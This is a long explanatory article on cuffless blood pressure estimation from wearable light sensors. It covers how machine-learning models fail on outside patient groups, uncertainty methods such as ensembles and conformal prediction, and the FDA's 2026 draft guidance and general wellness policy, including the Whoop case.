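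General models can also fail when researchers test them directly on intensive care patients. In *Accuracy of non-invasive cuffless blood pressure in the intensive care unit*, a general model estimated blood pressure from pulse arrival time, the delay between the heart's electrical signal and the pulse's arrival at a sensor. The model was not accurate in critically ill patients and missed clinically important situations. More complex models fitted to each patient did significantly better.

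### Nine training sets, four outside datasets

In a larger comparison, Moulaeifard and colleagues (2025) built nine training sets from PulseDB, the collection of hospital recordings from Boston and Seoul. The sets differed in hospital and in how the data were split. The researchers trained a neural network on each set and tested it on the four datasets that González and colleagues had used. Without calibration, the MAE for new patients from PulseDB was 13.9 mmHg for systolic and 8.5 mmHg for diastolic pressure. On the external datasets, also without calibration, it ranged from 10.0 to 18.6 mmHg for systolic and from 5.9 to 10.3 mmHg for diastolic pressure.

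The external range roughly covers the errors from the best of the nine training sets for each dataset. Across all nine, the systolic MAE ran from 10 to 45 mmHg. A developer could not know beforehand which training set would suit a new group of patients, and one chosen after seeing the results would need testing on a fresh dataset.

The fairest comparison is between the two hospitals, because both sets of recordings were cleaned by the same rules. Each network did better than always guessing the median on new patients at its own hospital, but not at the other hospital. The network trained in Boston had a systolic MAE of 15.5 mmHg on new Boston patients and 14.9 in Seoul, where pressures vary less and always guessing the median also gives 14.9. The network trained in Seoul had an MAE of 12.7 on new patients there and 20.3 in Boston, where always guessing the median gives 17.7.

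The next table applies the same check to the four outside datasets. The first column gives the errors González and colleagues reported for always guessing each dataset's own average. The second gives the calculated error from always guessing 115.5 mmHg, the average in the Seoul training data, assuming normally distributed pressures. The last two columns give the results for networks trained on one hospital's data and intended for new patients.

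| Dataset | Guessing the dataset's own average | Guessing the Seoul average | Network trained in Seoul | Network trained in Boston |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensors (intensive care) | 17.6 | about 24 | 18.5 | 35.7 |
| UCI (intensive care) | 17.6 | about 22 | 25.1 | 40.6 |
| PPG-BP (seated patients) | 16.4 | about 19 | 18.7 | 35.7 |
| BCG (mostly healthy volunteers) | 12.3 | about 13 | 10.1 | 17.1 |

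The Seoul network did better than always predicting the Seoul average on every dataset except UCI, so some of what it learned carried over to them. But always predicting the new group's own average pressure would have done better than the network on three of the four datasets. The exception is BCG, which has only 40 people.

The Boston network's MAE was 15.5 mmHg on new patients from PulseDB but more than twice that on Sensors and UCI, which other researchers had prepared from intensive care recordings at the same Boston hospital. Differences in blood pressure can't explain the gap. The average in Sensors is about 11 mmHg higher than in the Boston training data, but always predicting the training average would give an MAE of only about 20 there. The network was probably reacting to how the signals had been selected, filtered and cut. If so, a model can fail even on the same kind of patients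 because of data processing, and a failure on an outside dataset does not prove that its patients are physiologically different.

For networks trained on Seoul data, errors tended to grow with the difference between the pressures in the training and test data. Moulaeifard and colleagues therefore reweighted the training examples by pressure, using the distribution of pressures in each external dataset. Reweighting reduced the error in 40 of 72 comparisons. Systolic error fell by 2.7 mmHg on average, but most of that improvement came from the networks trained on Boston data, which had the largest errors. The error of one of these fell from 43.7 to 20.4 mmHg on the UCI dataset, which is still worse than guessing that dataset's average. The error of another network, trained on data from both hospitals, rose from 32.5 to 45.8 mmHg on the same dataset. Networks trained on the combined data generally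 did worse on external datasets than those trained on Seoul data alone.

### A day and a night with a wrist sensor

Hospital recordings contain no commuting, housework or ordinary sleep. *Conformal prediction quantifies wearable cuffless blood pressure with certainty* (Shen, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2025) used recordings from 483 people in Aurora-BP who wore a wrist device for 24 hours. An arm cuff measured reference blood pressure every half hour by day and every hour at night. The model combined many small decision trees and used seven features of the PPG and the heart's electrical signal. Each person's data appeared in only one of the training, calibration and test sets.

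The MAE over 24 hours was 14.3 mmHg for systolic and 9.8 mmHg for diastolic pressure. The cuff readings had a systolic SD of 20 mmHg, so always guessing the average would give an MAE of about 16. In a representative test round, the correlation between estimated and reference systolic pressure was 0.30 by day and 0.38 at night.

The average systolic error over 24 hours was only −0.2 mmHg because the day and night errors nearly cancelled out. Estimates were 3.1 mmHg too low by day and 2.8 mmHg too high at night, so the model understated the average difference between day and night by about 6 mmHg. Potail and colleagues note that pressure falls by 10% to 20% during sleep in many people, and that people without this fall have a higher risk of heart disease. For someone with a daytime pressure of 125 mmHg, a 10% fall is 12.5 mmHg, and an error of 6 mmHg would be about half of that. Night-time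 readings are one of the main reasons for wearing such a device, and doctors would look for this fall in them.

Potail and colleagues describe the errors on Aurora-BP and external datasets as several times larger than those most often reported in the literature. Most of that gap probably comes from leakage and other faults in the earlier tests rather than from the move to daily life. Shen and colleagues found a systolic error of 14.3 mmHg, close to the 13.9 mmHg that Moulaeifard and colleagues found for new patients in hospital. The comparison is loose because the models, signals and references differ.

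The study is also not an external test, because all its data came from one project with one type of device. Cisnal and colleagues obtained a systolic MAE of 11.4 mmHg on Aurora-BP's daily-life recordings with a model that also used personal characteristics such as age. Part of that improvement may come from predicting a person's usual pressure better.

### What another dataset cannot settle

Two independently collected datasets can share the same bias. Dockès and colleagues give the example of severely ill patients, who are hard to recruit everywhere. Arterial-line labels have a similar problem. If doctors in Boston and Seoul both catheterise half of the patients with high pressure and 5% of the rest, a model trained in Boston learns the false risk of 53%, and a test in Seoul does not reveal the error. Exposing it requires reference readings from patients whom doctors would not normally catheterise.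 Outside hospitals, those readings usually come from a cuff, so the reference measurement changes along with the patients.

No external test covers people who are missing from every dataset. Potail and colleagues warn that models trained on recordings of hospitalised adults may not work for healthy users, people with high blood pressure living at home, pregnant women or children. The PPG-BP and Aurora-BP datasets fill only some of these gaps. Applying a low error from other groups to a group with no recordings assumes that the relation between signal and pressure is the same in both, which has not been tested. Potail and colleagues also know of no public dataset that follows people for weeks or months with repeated reference readings, several types of device and a record of skin tone.

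The cause of a poor result isn't clear from the result alone, and the remedy depends on the cause. A change in the mix of patients may call for reweighting, a new sensor for recalibration, and a changed relation between the inputs and the measured physiology for new labels. Butler and colleagues recommend mapping how the data were generated, including which patients were selected and which device recorded the data, before choosing a correction. A good result can also become outdated. Hospitals replace monitors, update software and change treatment guidelines, so even at the same hospital, later patients and their data may differ from those in the external test.

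## Whether a model can tell when it is unreliable

A proxy that is wrong for some patients could still be useful if staff knew which ones. One proposal is to report an uncertainty with every estimate, so that staff can rely on the proxy for most patients and use the cuff, wire or catheter when an estimate is doubtful. Harris, Bench and colleagues (2026), in *Good Practice Guide for quantifying uncertainties for machine learning models*, call a prediction without an uncertainty incomplete. Suppose a doctor treats systolic pressures above 140 mmHg and the proxy estimates 145. If the errors have an SD of 3 mmHg, the probability that the true pressure is above 140 is about 95%. With an SD of 15 mmHg, it is 63%, and another measurement is worth taking.

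Withholding an estimate is called abstention. *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (2026) traces research on the trade-off between errors and refusals to Chow in 1970. If a referral is a fraction c as bad as a wrong decision, staff should refer the patient when the chance of a wrong decision exceeds c. Suppose doctors consider an unneeded arterial line a quarter as bad as a wrong treatment. The estimate of 145 with an SD of 15 has a 37% chance of leading to the wrong decision, so the patient gets the line. With an SD of 3, the chance is 5%, so the patient does not get the line. Because these chances are calculated from the SD, the rule is reliable only if the SD is right.

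### Noise and ignorance

An estimate can be uncertain because the signal doesn't determine the pressure. Mehta and colleagues, for example, found near-identical pulses at different pressures. Statisticians call this aleatoric uncertainty. Recording more patients with the same sensor will not reduce it, though a better sensor or an additional signal might.

An estimate can also be uncertain because the training data contain few patients like the one being measured. This is epistemic uncertainty, and more labels from such patients would reduce it.

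The two kinds of uncertainty also need different responses at the bedside. If a loose clip is adding noise, a nurse can refit it and repeat the reading. If the model was not trained on similar patients, repeating the reading gives another unsupported estimate, and the patient needs the reference measurement. However, Harris and colleagues warn that the usual methods' estimates of the two uncertainties rise and fall together, so these methods separate them only roughly in practice.

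### A network that predicts its own variance

An ordinary blood pressure network outputs one number. To capture noise, researchers add a second output, the variance σ², and change the loss, which is the quantity that training makes as small as possible. The usual loss for a true pressure y and an estimate μ is the squared error, (y − μ)². The new one is

loss = ½ log σ² + (y − μ)² / (2σ²)

A larger σ reduces the fraction, most of all where errors are large, but always increases the logarithm. For an error of 20 mmHg, the loss is 4.3 with σ = 10 and 3.5 with σ = 20. For an error of 5 mmHg, it is 2.4 with σ = 10 and 3.0 with σ = 20. Over many segments that look alike, the loss is lowest when σ² equals their average squared error. The model can therefore learn σ from its errors on the training data, without uncertainty labels.

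Learning σ from the training data is also the method's weakness. For a pulse unlike those in the training data, σ is an extrapolation, as is the pressure estimate. If a large network memorises its training patients, its training errors shrink, and the σ it learns from them is too small for other patients.

### Several networks instead of one

An ensemble is a set of networks trained on the same data from different random starting points. Where the training data are plentiful, the networks end up with similar estimates. Where the data are thin, the estimates depend more on the starting point and tend to spread apart. With K networks whose average estimate is μ,

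total variance = (σ₁² + … + σ_K²) / K + ((μ₁ − μ)² + … + (μ_K − μ)²) / K

The σ terms describe noise, and the spread of the estimates represents model uncertainty. Suppose five networks each give σ = 10 mmHg, and their estimates are 110, 115, 120, 125 and 130 mmHg. The total variance is 100 from the noise plus 50 from the spread, which gives an SD of 12.2 mmHg. If the estimates were 90, 105, 120, 135 and 150 mmHg, the SD would be 23.5 mmHg.

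Monte Carlo dropout takes less compute than training several networks separately, because it uses one network and switches off a random part of it on each of several passes. The resulting estimates usually vary less than those of separately trained networks.

Neither method can detect an error that every network has learned from the same labels. If doctors' choices about who gets an arterial line distort the training data, all five networks will learn the distorted relation and give similar estimates.

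### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction turns any model's output into an interval with a guaranteed success rate. It needs labelled patients whom the researchers kept out of training, called the calibration set. (This has nothing to do with personal calibration.) For 90% intervals and a calibration set of 99 patients with one reading each, the procedure is:

1. For each calibration patient, compute a score that is large when the estimate is bad, such as |y − μ| / σ.
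2. Sort the 99 scores from smallest to largest.
3. Take the 90th and call it q. In general, for n patients and a permitted failure rate α, it is the score in place (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.
4. For a new patient, report the interval from μ − qσ to μ + qσ.

If q is 2 and a new patient has an estimate of 120 with σ = 12, the interval runs from 96 to 144. If the new patient resembles the calibration patients, the new score (the absolute error divided by σ) is equally likely to fall in any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. In 90 of them it is no larger than q, and the interval contains the true pressure. This holds whatever the shape of the errors or the quality of the model, although a poor model gets wide intervals.

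Conformal prediction assumes exchangeability, meaning that swapping the new patient with any calibration patient would not change the probability of the data. Cohort shift breaks this assumption, so the 90% coverage is no longer guaranteed, even though the screen still shows a 90% interval.

Exchangeability can be doubtful even within one hospital. Bench, Pfeffer and colleagues (2025), in *A systematic evaluation of uncertainty quantification techniques in deep learning*, applied conformal prediction to blood pressure networks trained on VitalDB. When the calibration and test segments came from the same patients, intervals meant to contain 68% of systolic readings contained 67% to 68%. With 45 calibration patients and 144 different test patients, they contained only 59% to 63%. The conformal step made these intervals worse, since the networks' original intervals had contained 65% to 68%.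 Intervals meant to contain 95% were close to their target.

Bench and colleagues suspect that the calibration and test patients were not similar enough, but chance alone may explain the result. The calibration set had 16,200 segments from 45 people, but if errors within a person are as alike as the pressures in PulseDB, those segments are equivalent to only about 70 independent readings. With so few, the true coverage of a 68% interval would typically be 5 or 6 percentage points off target.

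### The 2026 test on outside patients

Moulaeifard and colleagues tested these methods under cohort shift in a 2026 study. They trained networks on VitalDB surgical patients and tested them on 144 others, then on the same four outside datasets that González and colleagues had used. They trained each network five times and reported the median. The table gives systolic pressure results, in mmHg, for networks with the variance loss, alone and as an ensemble of five.

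| Test data | One network: MAE | One network: stated SD | Ensemble: MAE | Ensemble: stated SD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VitalDB, new patients | 12.83 | 10.92 | 12.33 | 11.59 |
| BCG | 13.59 | 11.13 | 12.76 | 12.62 |
| Sensors | 18.70 | 11.67 | 18.32 | 14.60 |
| UCI | 19.78 | 12.20 | 19.05 | 15.59 |
| PPG-BP | 19.33 | 12.58 | 16.83 | 16.90 |

On PPG-BP, the dataset of seated people with cuff readings, the single network's error was 51% higher than on VitalDB, but its predicted uncertainty was only 15% higher. A doctor relying on that uncertainty would have thought the estimates nearly as good as those on VitalDB.

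The stated uncertainty was too small even on VitalDB. If the errors are normally distributed around zero, the MAE of 12.83 mmHg there corresponds to an SD of about 16 mmHg, and a nominal 95% interval based on the stated SD would have contained about 82% of readings on VitalDB and 69% on PPG-BP. The five training runs also differed far more in stated uncertainty than in accuracy. On VitalDB, the middle half of the runs spanned 0.4 mmHg in MAE and 4.8 mmHg in stated SD, so a developer who checked only accuracy could have picked a badly overconfident network.

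The ensemble did better than the single network. On PPG-BP its error was smaller, and the part of its uncertainty that comes from disagreement among its members rose from 3.96 to 10.69 mmHg. Its total uncertainty grew by 46% and its error by 36%. On Sensors and UCI, however, its error grew by about half, while its uncertainty grew by 26% and 35%, respectively.

Disagreement between the network's repeated passes was not a useful measure of uncertainty on its own. When the researchers trained the network with ordinary squared error and light dropout, the SD across passes on VitalDB was only 1.05 mmHg, while the mean absolute error was 12.53 mmHg.

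Moulaeifard and colleagues then recalibrated the uncertainties on the 45 held-out VitalDB patients, using conformal prediction and two methods that rescale the variance. They graded the results with the Winkler score, which rewards narrow intervals and punishes misses:

score = width of interval + (2/α) × distance by which the true value falls outside

A 95% interval from 100 to 140 scores 40, its width, if it contains the true pressure. If the true pressure is 150, the interval misses by 10 and scores 40 + 40 × 10 = 440, where the second 40 is the penalty per unit missed. Lower scores are better. The last column of the next table gives a calculated baseline, the score of a fixed interval built from each dataset's own average and SD. For normally distributed pressures, this baseline score is about 4.7 SDs.

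| Test data | One network | Ensemble | Ensemble after conformal prediction | Fixed interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VitalDB, new patients | 98 | 89 | 76 | 89 |
| BCG | 137 | 92 | 78 | 72 |
| Sensors | 272 | 165 | 128 | 102 |
| UCI | 254 | 173 | 136 | 103 |
| PPG-BP | 193 | 131 | 110 | 96 |

Ensembling and recalibration together lowered the single network's score by 40% to 55% on the four outside datasets. This was a large improvement, but the fixed interval still did better on all four. The comparison slightly favors the fixed interval, because a developer would not know the new group's average and SD in advance, though a small survey with a cuff would supply them.

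Recalibration can also do harm. An ensemble trained with the squared error gave an SD of 3 mmHg on VitalDB, which was far too small, so the recalibration fitted there multiplied it several times over. On PPG-BP the same ensemble's SD was already 25 mmHg, but conformal prediction inflated it too, and the score worsened from 126 to 576. The resulting intervals were hundreds of mmHg wide, too wide to be informative about a patient.

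Moulaeifard and colleagues used one network design and four public datasets. These datasets differ from VitalDB in their sensors, patients, reference measurements and segment lengths, and the results cannot show which difference mattered most. They measured the shift only by comparing blood pressure distributions, and graded uncertainty with a single kind of score. They computed confidence intervals by resampling segments rather than people, so the intervals are probably too narrow. They also did not test whether the remaining readings were more accurate when the model abstained from the most uncertain ones.

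### What an overall rate can hide

Conformal prediction guarantees coverage only on average over all patients. A method that covers 90% of patients overall can cover 50% in one tenth of them and about 94% in the rest. All the failures could even fall in that tenth, in which case every interval for those patients would be wrong.

*Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* (2025) gives a hypothetical dermatology example in which 95% of patients are white and 5% are black. Coverage of 92% for white patients and 62% for black patients would satisfy an overall 90% guarantee. The same arithmetic would apply to intervals around pulse oximeter readings, whose error varies with skin pigmentation.

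Zhong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Is a Conformal Guarantee Fair?*, looked for such gaps in forecasts of Alzheimer's disease. They chose the highest-risk group for each patient characteristic before looking at the results. These groups got less coverage than promised in 57 of 68 combinations of group, model and forecast target, although overall coverage was at the promised level. The shortfall averaged 6.1 percentage points in groups at high clinical or genetic risk. Groups defined by age, sex, education or race had no shortfall on average, though some individual groups did.

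Each group can be calibrated separately, but small groups don't have enough patients. With n calibration patients, even an interval based on the largest score covers a new patient with probability n/(n + 1), so 95% coverage needs at least 19 patients. A tenth of the 45 calibration patients from VitalDB is four or five people, enough for about 80% coverage. Zhong and colleagues addressed this by pooling scores across several splits of the data and making each group's interval at least as wide as the general one. For the most impaired patients in one cohort, coverage rose from 83% to 90%, but the intervals became about twice as wide.

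Staff also have to know which groups to check. *Stochastic Grouping Conformal Prediction for Effective Subgroup Reliability* (2026) instead groups patients whose scores show similar patterns of uncertainty, without using characteristics such as race. In its tests on MIMIC-IV, a successor to the Boston archive, calibrating for each patient individually, the finest alternative, often gave much larger prediction sets that changed with the random split of the data.

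### What abstaining costs

Letting a model refuse to give an estimate helps only if its stated uncertainty is highest for the readings with the largest errors. Stating ±30 mmHg for every patient might be correct on average but gives no reason to refer one patient over another. Bench and colleagues compared stated uncertainty with actual error at small scale and found a poor match for every method, worst for new patients. Harris and colleagues leave the threshold for discarding an estimate to future work.

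A model's refusal to answer also changes what doctors do. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, gave 259 clinicians written cases of patients with acute respiratory failure. A model scored the likelihood of three causes, each with its own treatment. On the questions the model got wrong, clinicians chose correctly 62% of the time without it and 50% when they saw its answer. Replacing the wrong answers with a message that the model deferred to the clinician recovered part of the lost accuracy. But clinicians who saw that message left more patients untreated than clinicians working without a model, even though they had confirmed beforehand that a withheld answer could be positive or negative.

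This was close to a best case for abstention, because the researchers used the true diagnoses to decide what to hide. The cases were written and did not involve blood pressure. Still, the results contradicted the usual assumption that a refusal returns the doctor to ordinary care, and a blank reading on a pressure monitor might also falsely reassure staff. *OmniMed-Jev* (2026) cites a finding that abstention can harm patients with under-represented conditions even when a model's overall calibration looks good.

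Refusing readings can make a model look more accurate than it is, just as discarding extreme pressures from a test set does. For example, a proxy may refuse many of the lowest pressures if patients in shock have weak finger pulses. In the extreme case, refusing the half of VitalDB readings furthest from the average would cut the MAE of a fixed guess from 15.1 to 6.1 mmHg, even though the guess does not use the light signal. A fair report includes the share of readings refused, the error at several refusal rates, and the error of a fixed guess on the same kept readings.

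A validation study should also report how it counts the refused cases. *Diagnostic performance and clinical implications for enhancing a hybrid quantitative flow ratio* tested using the pressure wire only when QFR lies between 0.77 and 0.87. It reports an accuracy of 90.3%, with 56.7% fewer wire measurements. The 90.3% seems to cover only decisions made without the wire, because it lies between the accuracies reported for arteries below and above that range, 93.6% and 86.8%. If so, counting the wire-measured arteries as correct would raise it to 94.5%, about the same as the 95% from Westra and colleagues. The study also found that a narrower range, from 0.79 to 0.83, would avoid the wire in 88.7% of patients for a target accuracy of 90%.

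## Prospective tests and what regulators ask for

Most of the blood pressure results above come from existing recordings. In a prospective test, researchers write the plan first, recruit people to fit it, and take the device's estimate and the reference reading from each person at the same time. This tests the whole device, including its strap, its sensor and the readings it rejects. Researchers can also create situations that archives rarely contain, such as a healthy person whose pressure rises by 20 mmHg shortly after calibration.

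Few manufacturers have run such tests. Potail and colleagues cite a 2022 search that covered 205 commercial cuffless devices and found validity testing of any kind for only 11. None had been tested under IEEE 1708, an engineering standard for wearable cuffless devices. They also cite a pooled analysis of 16 validation studies with 974 participants, or about 61 per study. The average difference from the reference was 3.4 mmHg for systolic and 1.2 mmHg for diastolic pressure, both within the usual limit of 5 mmHg. But the results varied between studies far more than chance would explain, and the analysis did not assess the spread of the errors.

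### The FDA's draft of January 2026

The most detailed official description of such a study is the FDA's *Cuffless Non-invasive Blood Pressure Measuring Devices* (2026), a draft guidance issued on 23 January. McCarty (2026), in *FDA tackles BP wearables in new draft guidance*, connects it to sales of unauthorised devices to the public. In August 2026 the FDA's web page still marked the guidance as a draft and "not for implementation", and even a final version would contain recommendations, not legal requirements. However, the FDA says the recommendations reflect its current review practices, so companies seeking permission to sell a device can expect reviewers to apply similar standards now.

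The FDA recommends comparing intermittent blood pressure devices with readings taken by a trained person using a cuff and stethoscope, and continuous devices with an arterial line.

Romagnoli and colleagues found that arterial lines read about 4 mmHg above an arm cuff in their patients, even without underdamping. A spot-check watch that learned from hospital data to reproduce arterial-line pressure perfectly could therefore start with a mean error close to the 5 mmHg that the FDA allows when tested against a cuff.

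The main criterion is a mean error within 5 mmHg of zero and an SD below 8 mmHg. A second criterion, from the international standard for cuff devices (ISO 81060-2), lowers the permitted SD as the mean error grows, to keep 85% of errors within 10 mmHg. A device with no mean error can have an SD of 6.9 mmHg, but one with a mean error of 5 mmHg can have an SD of only 4.8 mmHg. The FDA prefers these criteria to those in IEEE 1708, which it considers statistically unjustified.

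### Three tests, scored separately

The draft describes three tests, and the ones a device needs depend on how it gets from signal to pressure.

| Test | Which devices need it | When the readings take place |
|---|---|---|
| Static | Every device that reports an absolute pressure | At rest, shortly after any calibration |
| Stability | Devices that start from a known pressure or store an earlier state | Through the whole period for which the label promises accuracy |
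| Change | The same devices, and those that use details such as age or weight for calibration | After blood pressure has risen or fallen |

The static test is hard for a device without personal calibration, because the device can't pass by always guessing the average pressure and needs information about each person. A calibrated device already has that information from a cuff reading just taken, so passing the static test shows little more than that the person's pressure has not changed since.

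If resting pressure changes between calibration and test with an SD of 5 mmHg, the device that only repeats its last cuff reading has a mean error of about zero and an error SD of 5 mmHg, so it passes. If a person's pressure then rises from 120 to 140 mmHg, the device still displays 120, an error of 20 mmHg.

The change test is meant to catch this. The FDA counts a change as large if pressure is at least 15 mmHg (systolic) or 10 mmHg (diastolic) away from its value at calibration. At least 30% of the readings should be large rises and at least 30% large falls, because a device tested only on rises could pass by drifting upwards.

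The repeating device reads too low after a rise and too high after a fall, so its mean error can still be zero and only the SD exposes it. If every large change is exactly 15 mmHg and the other 40% of readings have not moved, then

SD = √(0.6 × 15²) = 11.6 mmHg

Adding the ordinary scatter of 5 mmHg raises the SD to 12.6 mmHg, so the device clearly fails. For diastolic pressure, changes of 10 mmHg give an SD of 7.7 mmHg without scatter, just under the limit, and 9.2 mmHg with it. The FDA also recommends scoring the change test only on people whose pressure changed enough, so that unresponsive participants don't dilute the result.

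A device that follows half of every change is harder to detect. When pressure rises from 120 to 135 mmHg, it displays about 127. Its errors after large changes are 7.5 mmHg instead of 15, and with the same scatter its SD is 7.7, which meets the main criterion. If the changes were 20 mmHg, its SD would be 9.2 and it would fail. A fairly insensitive device can therefore pass with the minimum changes in the draft.

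The FDA recommends judging the tests independently, without pooling their readings. Suppose a manufacturer combined three static readings with every reading from the change test. The repeating device would then have a systolic SD of

√((3 × 5² + 12.6²) / 4) = 7.7 mmHg

and would pass. With enough readings at rest, any device could hide a failure to follow changes.

The cause of a blood pressure change also matters. Exercise raises heart rate along with blood pressure, so a model that relies mainly on heart rate could do well after exercise but miss a pressure rise caused by a drug. Cooling near the sensor can move a pulse feature in the opposite direction to pressure. The FDA notes that natural changes are often more representative of real use than induced ones but harder to obtain in a study, and it asks companies to discuss in advance how they plan to include them.

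A device that takes the user's age as an input needs a change test, because it might be estimating the typical pressure for that age. A neural network can infer age from the shape of the pulse, so it might do the same without that input. However, the draft's general rule would require only the static test for a network with no calibration or personal inputs. The FDA says that devices using machine learning may need further evaluation, but does not specify what kind.

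### Who takes part, and in what position

For a device meant for adults aged 21 to 50, the FDA recommends at least 85 participants in that age range, with at least 30% of each sex. It typically recommends at least 85 more for each special population the device is meant for, such as people over 50, children, pregnant women, people with irregular heart rhythms and people taking drugs that act on the blood vessels. Among the participants over 50, at least 20% should come from the oldest decade. A device for adults of all ages that also covers irregular rhythms would need at least 255 people, and it would have to meet the criteria in each group.

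Even with 85 people, a device with a true SD of 9 mmHg has about an 8% chance of showing an SD below 8, if errors are normally distributed and each person contributes one error. It would have to get a low SD by chance again in each further test and group, which is another reason to score them separately.

The draft also recommends that at least 25% of participants come from each of three bands of the Monk Skin Tone scale, which runs from 1 (lightest) to 10 (darkest). The bands are 1 to 4, 5 to 7, and 8 to 10. To follow this recommendation, a study of 85 people would need at least 22 in each band.

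Enrolling these people doesn't by itself reveal an error that affects them. Suppose a device reads 8 mmHg too high on average in the 22 people with the darkest skin and has no mean error in the other 63, with an SD of 5 in both groups. Across all 85 people, the mean error is 2.1 mmHg and the SD is 6.1, well within the main limits. The error appears only when researchers report the bands separately, and 22 people are enough to detect a mean error of 8 mmHg but not to measure the SD precisely. The FDA says it may take a larger sample to show that demographic factors do not affect performance. Potail and colleagues describe skin tone as a plausible but undemonstrated risk for light-based blood pressure estimates. By contrast, there is direct evidence of errors in pulse oximeters, for which the FDA has separate draft guidance. *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor,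 2026) reports that finalising that guidance is among the agency's second-tier priorities for fiscal 2027.

In the standard tests, people sit at rest. Potail and colleagues describe a commercial optical bracelet that met the ISO 81060-2 criteria when people sat with the wrist at heart level. The SD of its errors rose to about 10 mmHg when they lay down and about 12.5 mmHg when they stood. With an SD of 10 mmHg, the limits of agreement would be about 20 mmHg either side of the mean error, which is a serious problem for a device that people buy to measure pressure during sleep.

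In its draft, the FDA says that manufacturers may need to do further tests to claim accuracy during sleep, walking or exercise, but it does not define those tests. ISO 81060-3, the international standard for continuous devices, does not fill this gap because it explicitly excludes errors caused by movement.

### Drift after calibration

Calibration goes out of date. New medication, disease, ageing, a tighter strap or a slightly different sensor position can each change the light signal without changing blood pressure. Potail and colleagues warn that a device keeps producing plausible numbers after its calibration has become invalid, so the user cannot tell that anything is wrong. They recommend reporting how the error changes with time since calibration. A study that calibrates and tests the device on people in one session measures its error only when it is most accurate.

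The stability test covers the full period claimed on the label. In the FDA's example, a device labelled as accurate for 28 days after a cuff calibration has a static test on day 1 and stability tests around day 14 and on day 28. Where possible, researchers should vary the time of day, because blood pressure follows a daily rhythm and a device always calibrated at 9 in the morning might be wrong at 9 in the evening.

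A simple model of drift shows how the result limits the label. Suppose the errors have an SD of 6 mmHg on the first day, and that each person's calibration then wanders randomly, which adds 1 mmHg² to the error variance per day:

SD after t days = √(36 + t)

The SD is 7.1 mmHg after 14 days, 7.5 after 21 days and 8.0 after 28 days, when the device no longer meets the criterion. The manufacturer could still claim 21 days.

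A stability test can also miss a failure. If participants' health and treatment stay the same for 28 days, a device that only repeats its calibration reading may pass, because each person's pressure stays close to where it started. People whose treatment has changed are the most likely to need a new calibration, and their doctors are the ones who most want to see the effect.

Potail and colleagues note that periodic recalibration with a cuff helps only if people do it. Software could instead detect drift and tell the user to recalibrate, but researchers have paid little attention to this approach. One difficulty is that a change in the signal looks the same whether the pressure has changed or the calibration has drifted.

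The FDA recommends testing continuous devices against an arterial line. If a device relies on a calibration, the FDA also recommends testing it at the middle and end of the labelled period. For a 28-day label, a participant would need a line on three separate days or would have to keep one in for weeks. A device without calibration avoids this problem.

*FDA Clears First Continuous Cuffless Blood Pressure Ring* (Yesil, 2026) reports that the FDA has cleared a ring made by Happy Health that measures blood pressure continuously and needs no cuff calibration. The company compared the ring with arterial lines in 85 patients. Arterial lines are a stronger reference than most wearables have been tested against, but 85 is the draft's minimum for one population, so the study cannot also supply the additional 85 people over 50 that the draft recommends. Yesil notes that clearance does not show that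 wearing the ring improves health.

### Wearables that skip device review

Some wearables can display blood pressure without any of these tests. On 6 January 2026, 17 days before the cuffless draft, the FDA revised *General Wellness* (2026), its policy on low-risk products that promote a healthy lifestyle. It does not intend to check whether these products are medical devices, or to enforce the device rules on them, including review before sale. The revision extends the policy to non-invasive sensors that estimate quantities such as blood pressure and oxygen saturation, if the manufacturer offers the numbers only for wellness.

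A product loses this treatment if its maker presents it as a way to diagnose or manage a disease, or as a substitute for a cleared device. Its labels and screens may not mention diagnostic thresholds, claim medical-grade accuracy or recommend treatment. The product may tell a user that seeing a professional could help, as long as the message names no disease and does not call the reading abnormal. One of the FDA's examples, a wristband that reports sleep, pulse rate and blood pressure from PPG, qualifies "provided the product has validated values for blood pressure".

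The policy gives testing by the manufacturer and peer-reviewed clinical literature as examples of how a product can be "validated", but it sets no number of participants, no error limit and no requirement for a change test. The FDA states that coverage by the policy does not establish that a product is safe or effective. The same sensor showing the same number could therefore need all three tests or none of them, depending on what its maker says it is for.

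The revision followed a dispute with Whoop, a Boston company that sells a fitness wristband. Its Blood Pressure Insights feature gives daily estimates based on heart rate and blood flow during sleep, according to the trade news site MedTech Dive. In July 2025 the FDA sent Whoop a warning letter that treated the feature as an unauthorised medical device. According to King & Spalding's *FDA Updates General Wellness and Clinical Decision Support Guidance Documents* (2026), the agency argued that blood pressure readings are inherently associated with diagnosing high and low blood pressure. Whoop replied that it did not intend the feature for diagnosis. After the policy changed and Whoop modified the feature, the FDA closed the case in June 2026, stating in its letter *WHOOP, Inc* (2026) that it does not intend to enforce the device rules on the modified version.

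*FDA relaxes oversight of general wellness devices, CDS software* (Al-Faruque, 2026) reports that the agency's commissioner, Marty Makary, defended the policy as giving companies and investors predictability. He said that if a company does not claim medical-grade accuracy, the market should decide, and doctors can choose which products to recommend. He also argued that a one-time approval suits software poorly because software keeps improving.

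In *WHOOP, There It Is*, medical device consultant Karow (2026) argues against the FDA's earlier position on legal grounds. In 2016 Congress exempted general wellness software from the definition of a medical device. Karow argues that if every measurement that could help diagnose a disease made a product a medical device, that exemption would mean nothing, and bathroom scales would need review because weight is associated with obesity.

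Karow does not fully agree with Whoop. The company's feature must be calibrated with a blood pressure cuff, which is a medical device, and this suggests to her that the feature does a medical device's work. Whoop also sold it in its most expensive subscription, alongside features that the FDA had cleared. She finds the new policy unclear about practical matters such as whether an app may colour readings green, yellow and orange. The law firm King & Spalding notes that the FDA issued the policy without a draft or a public comment period. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Oversight of General Wellness Products* adds that the policy does not specifically address products that use AI.

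The market argument depends on whether buyers can notice errors. A person can check a bathroom scale with a known weight, but someone whose wristband shows 131 mmHg has no reason to doubt it. The PPG model analysed earlier would give roughly that estimate, on average, to people whose true pressure is 160 mmHg, and they might put off a cuff measurement because the number seems fine. A calibrated device that stays close to its starting reading would look even more convincing.

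Other buyers would never have measured their blood pressure without the device, and a message suggesting a check-up could prompt some of them to see a doctor. Whether that benefit outweighs the risk depends on how many people use a wearable in place of a cuff. The FDA cited evidence in its warning letter that some Whoop users monitored their high blood pressure with the feature, but Karow points out that the agency did not say how many. Requiring the manufacturer to publish the results of a static test and a change test would reduce the risk without classing the wristband as a medical device.

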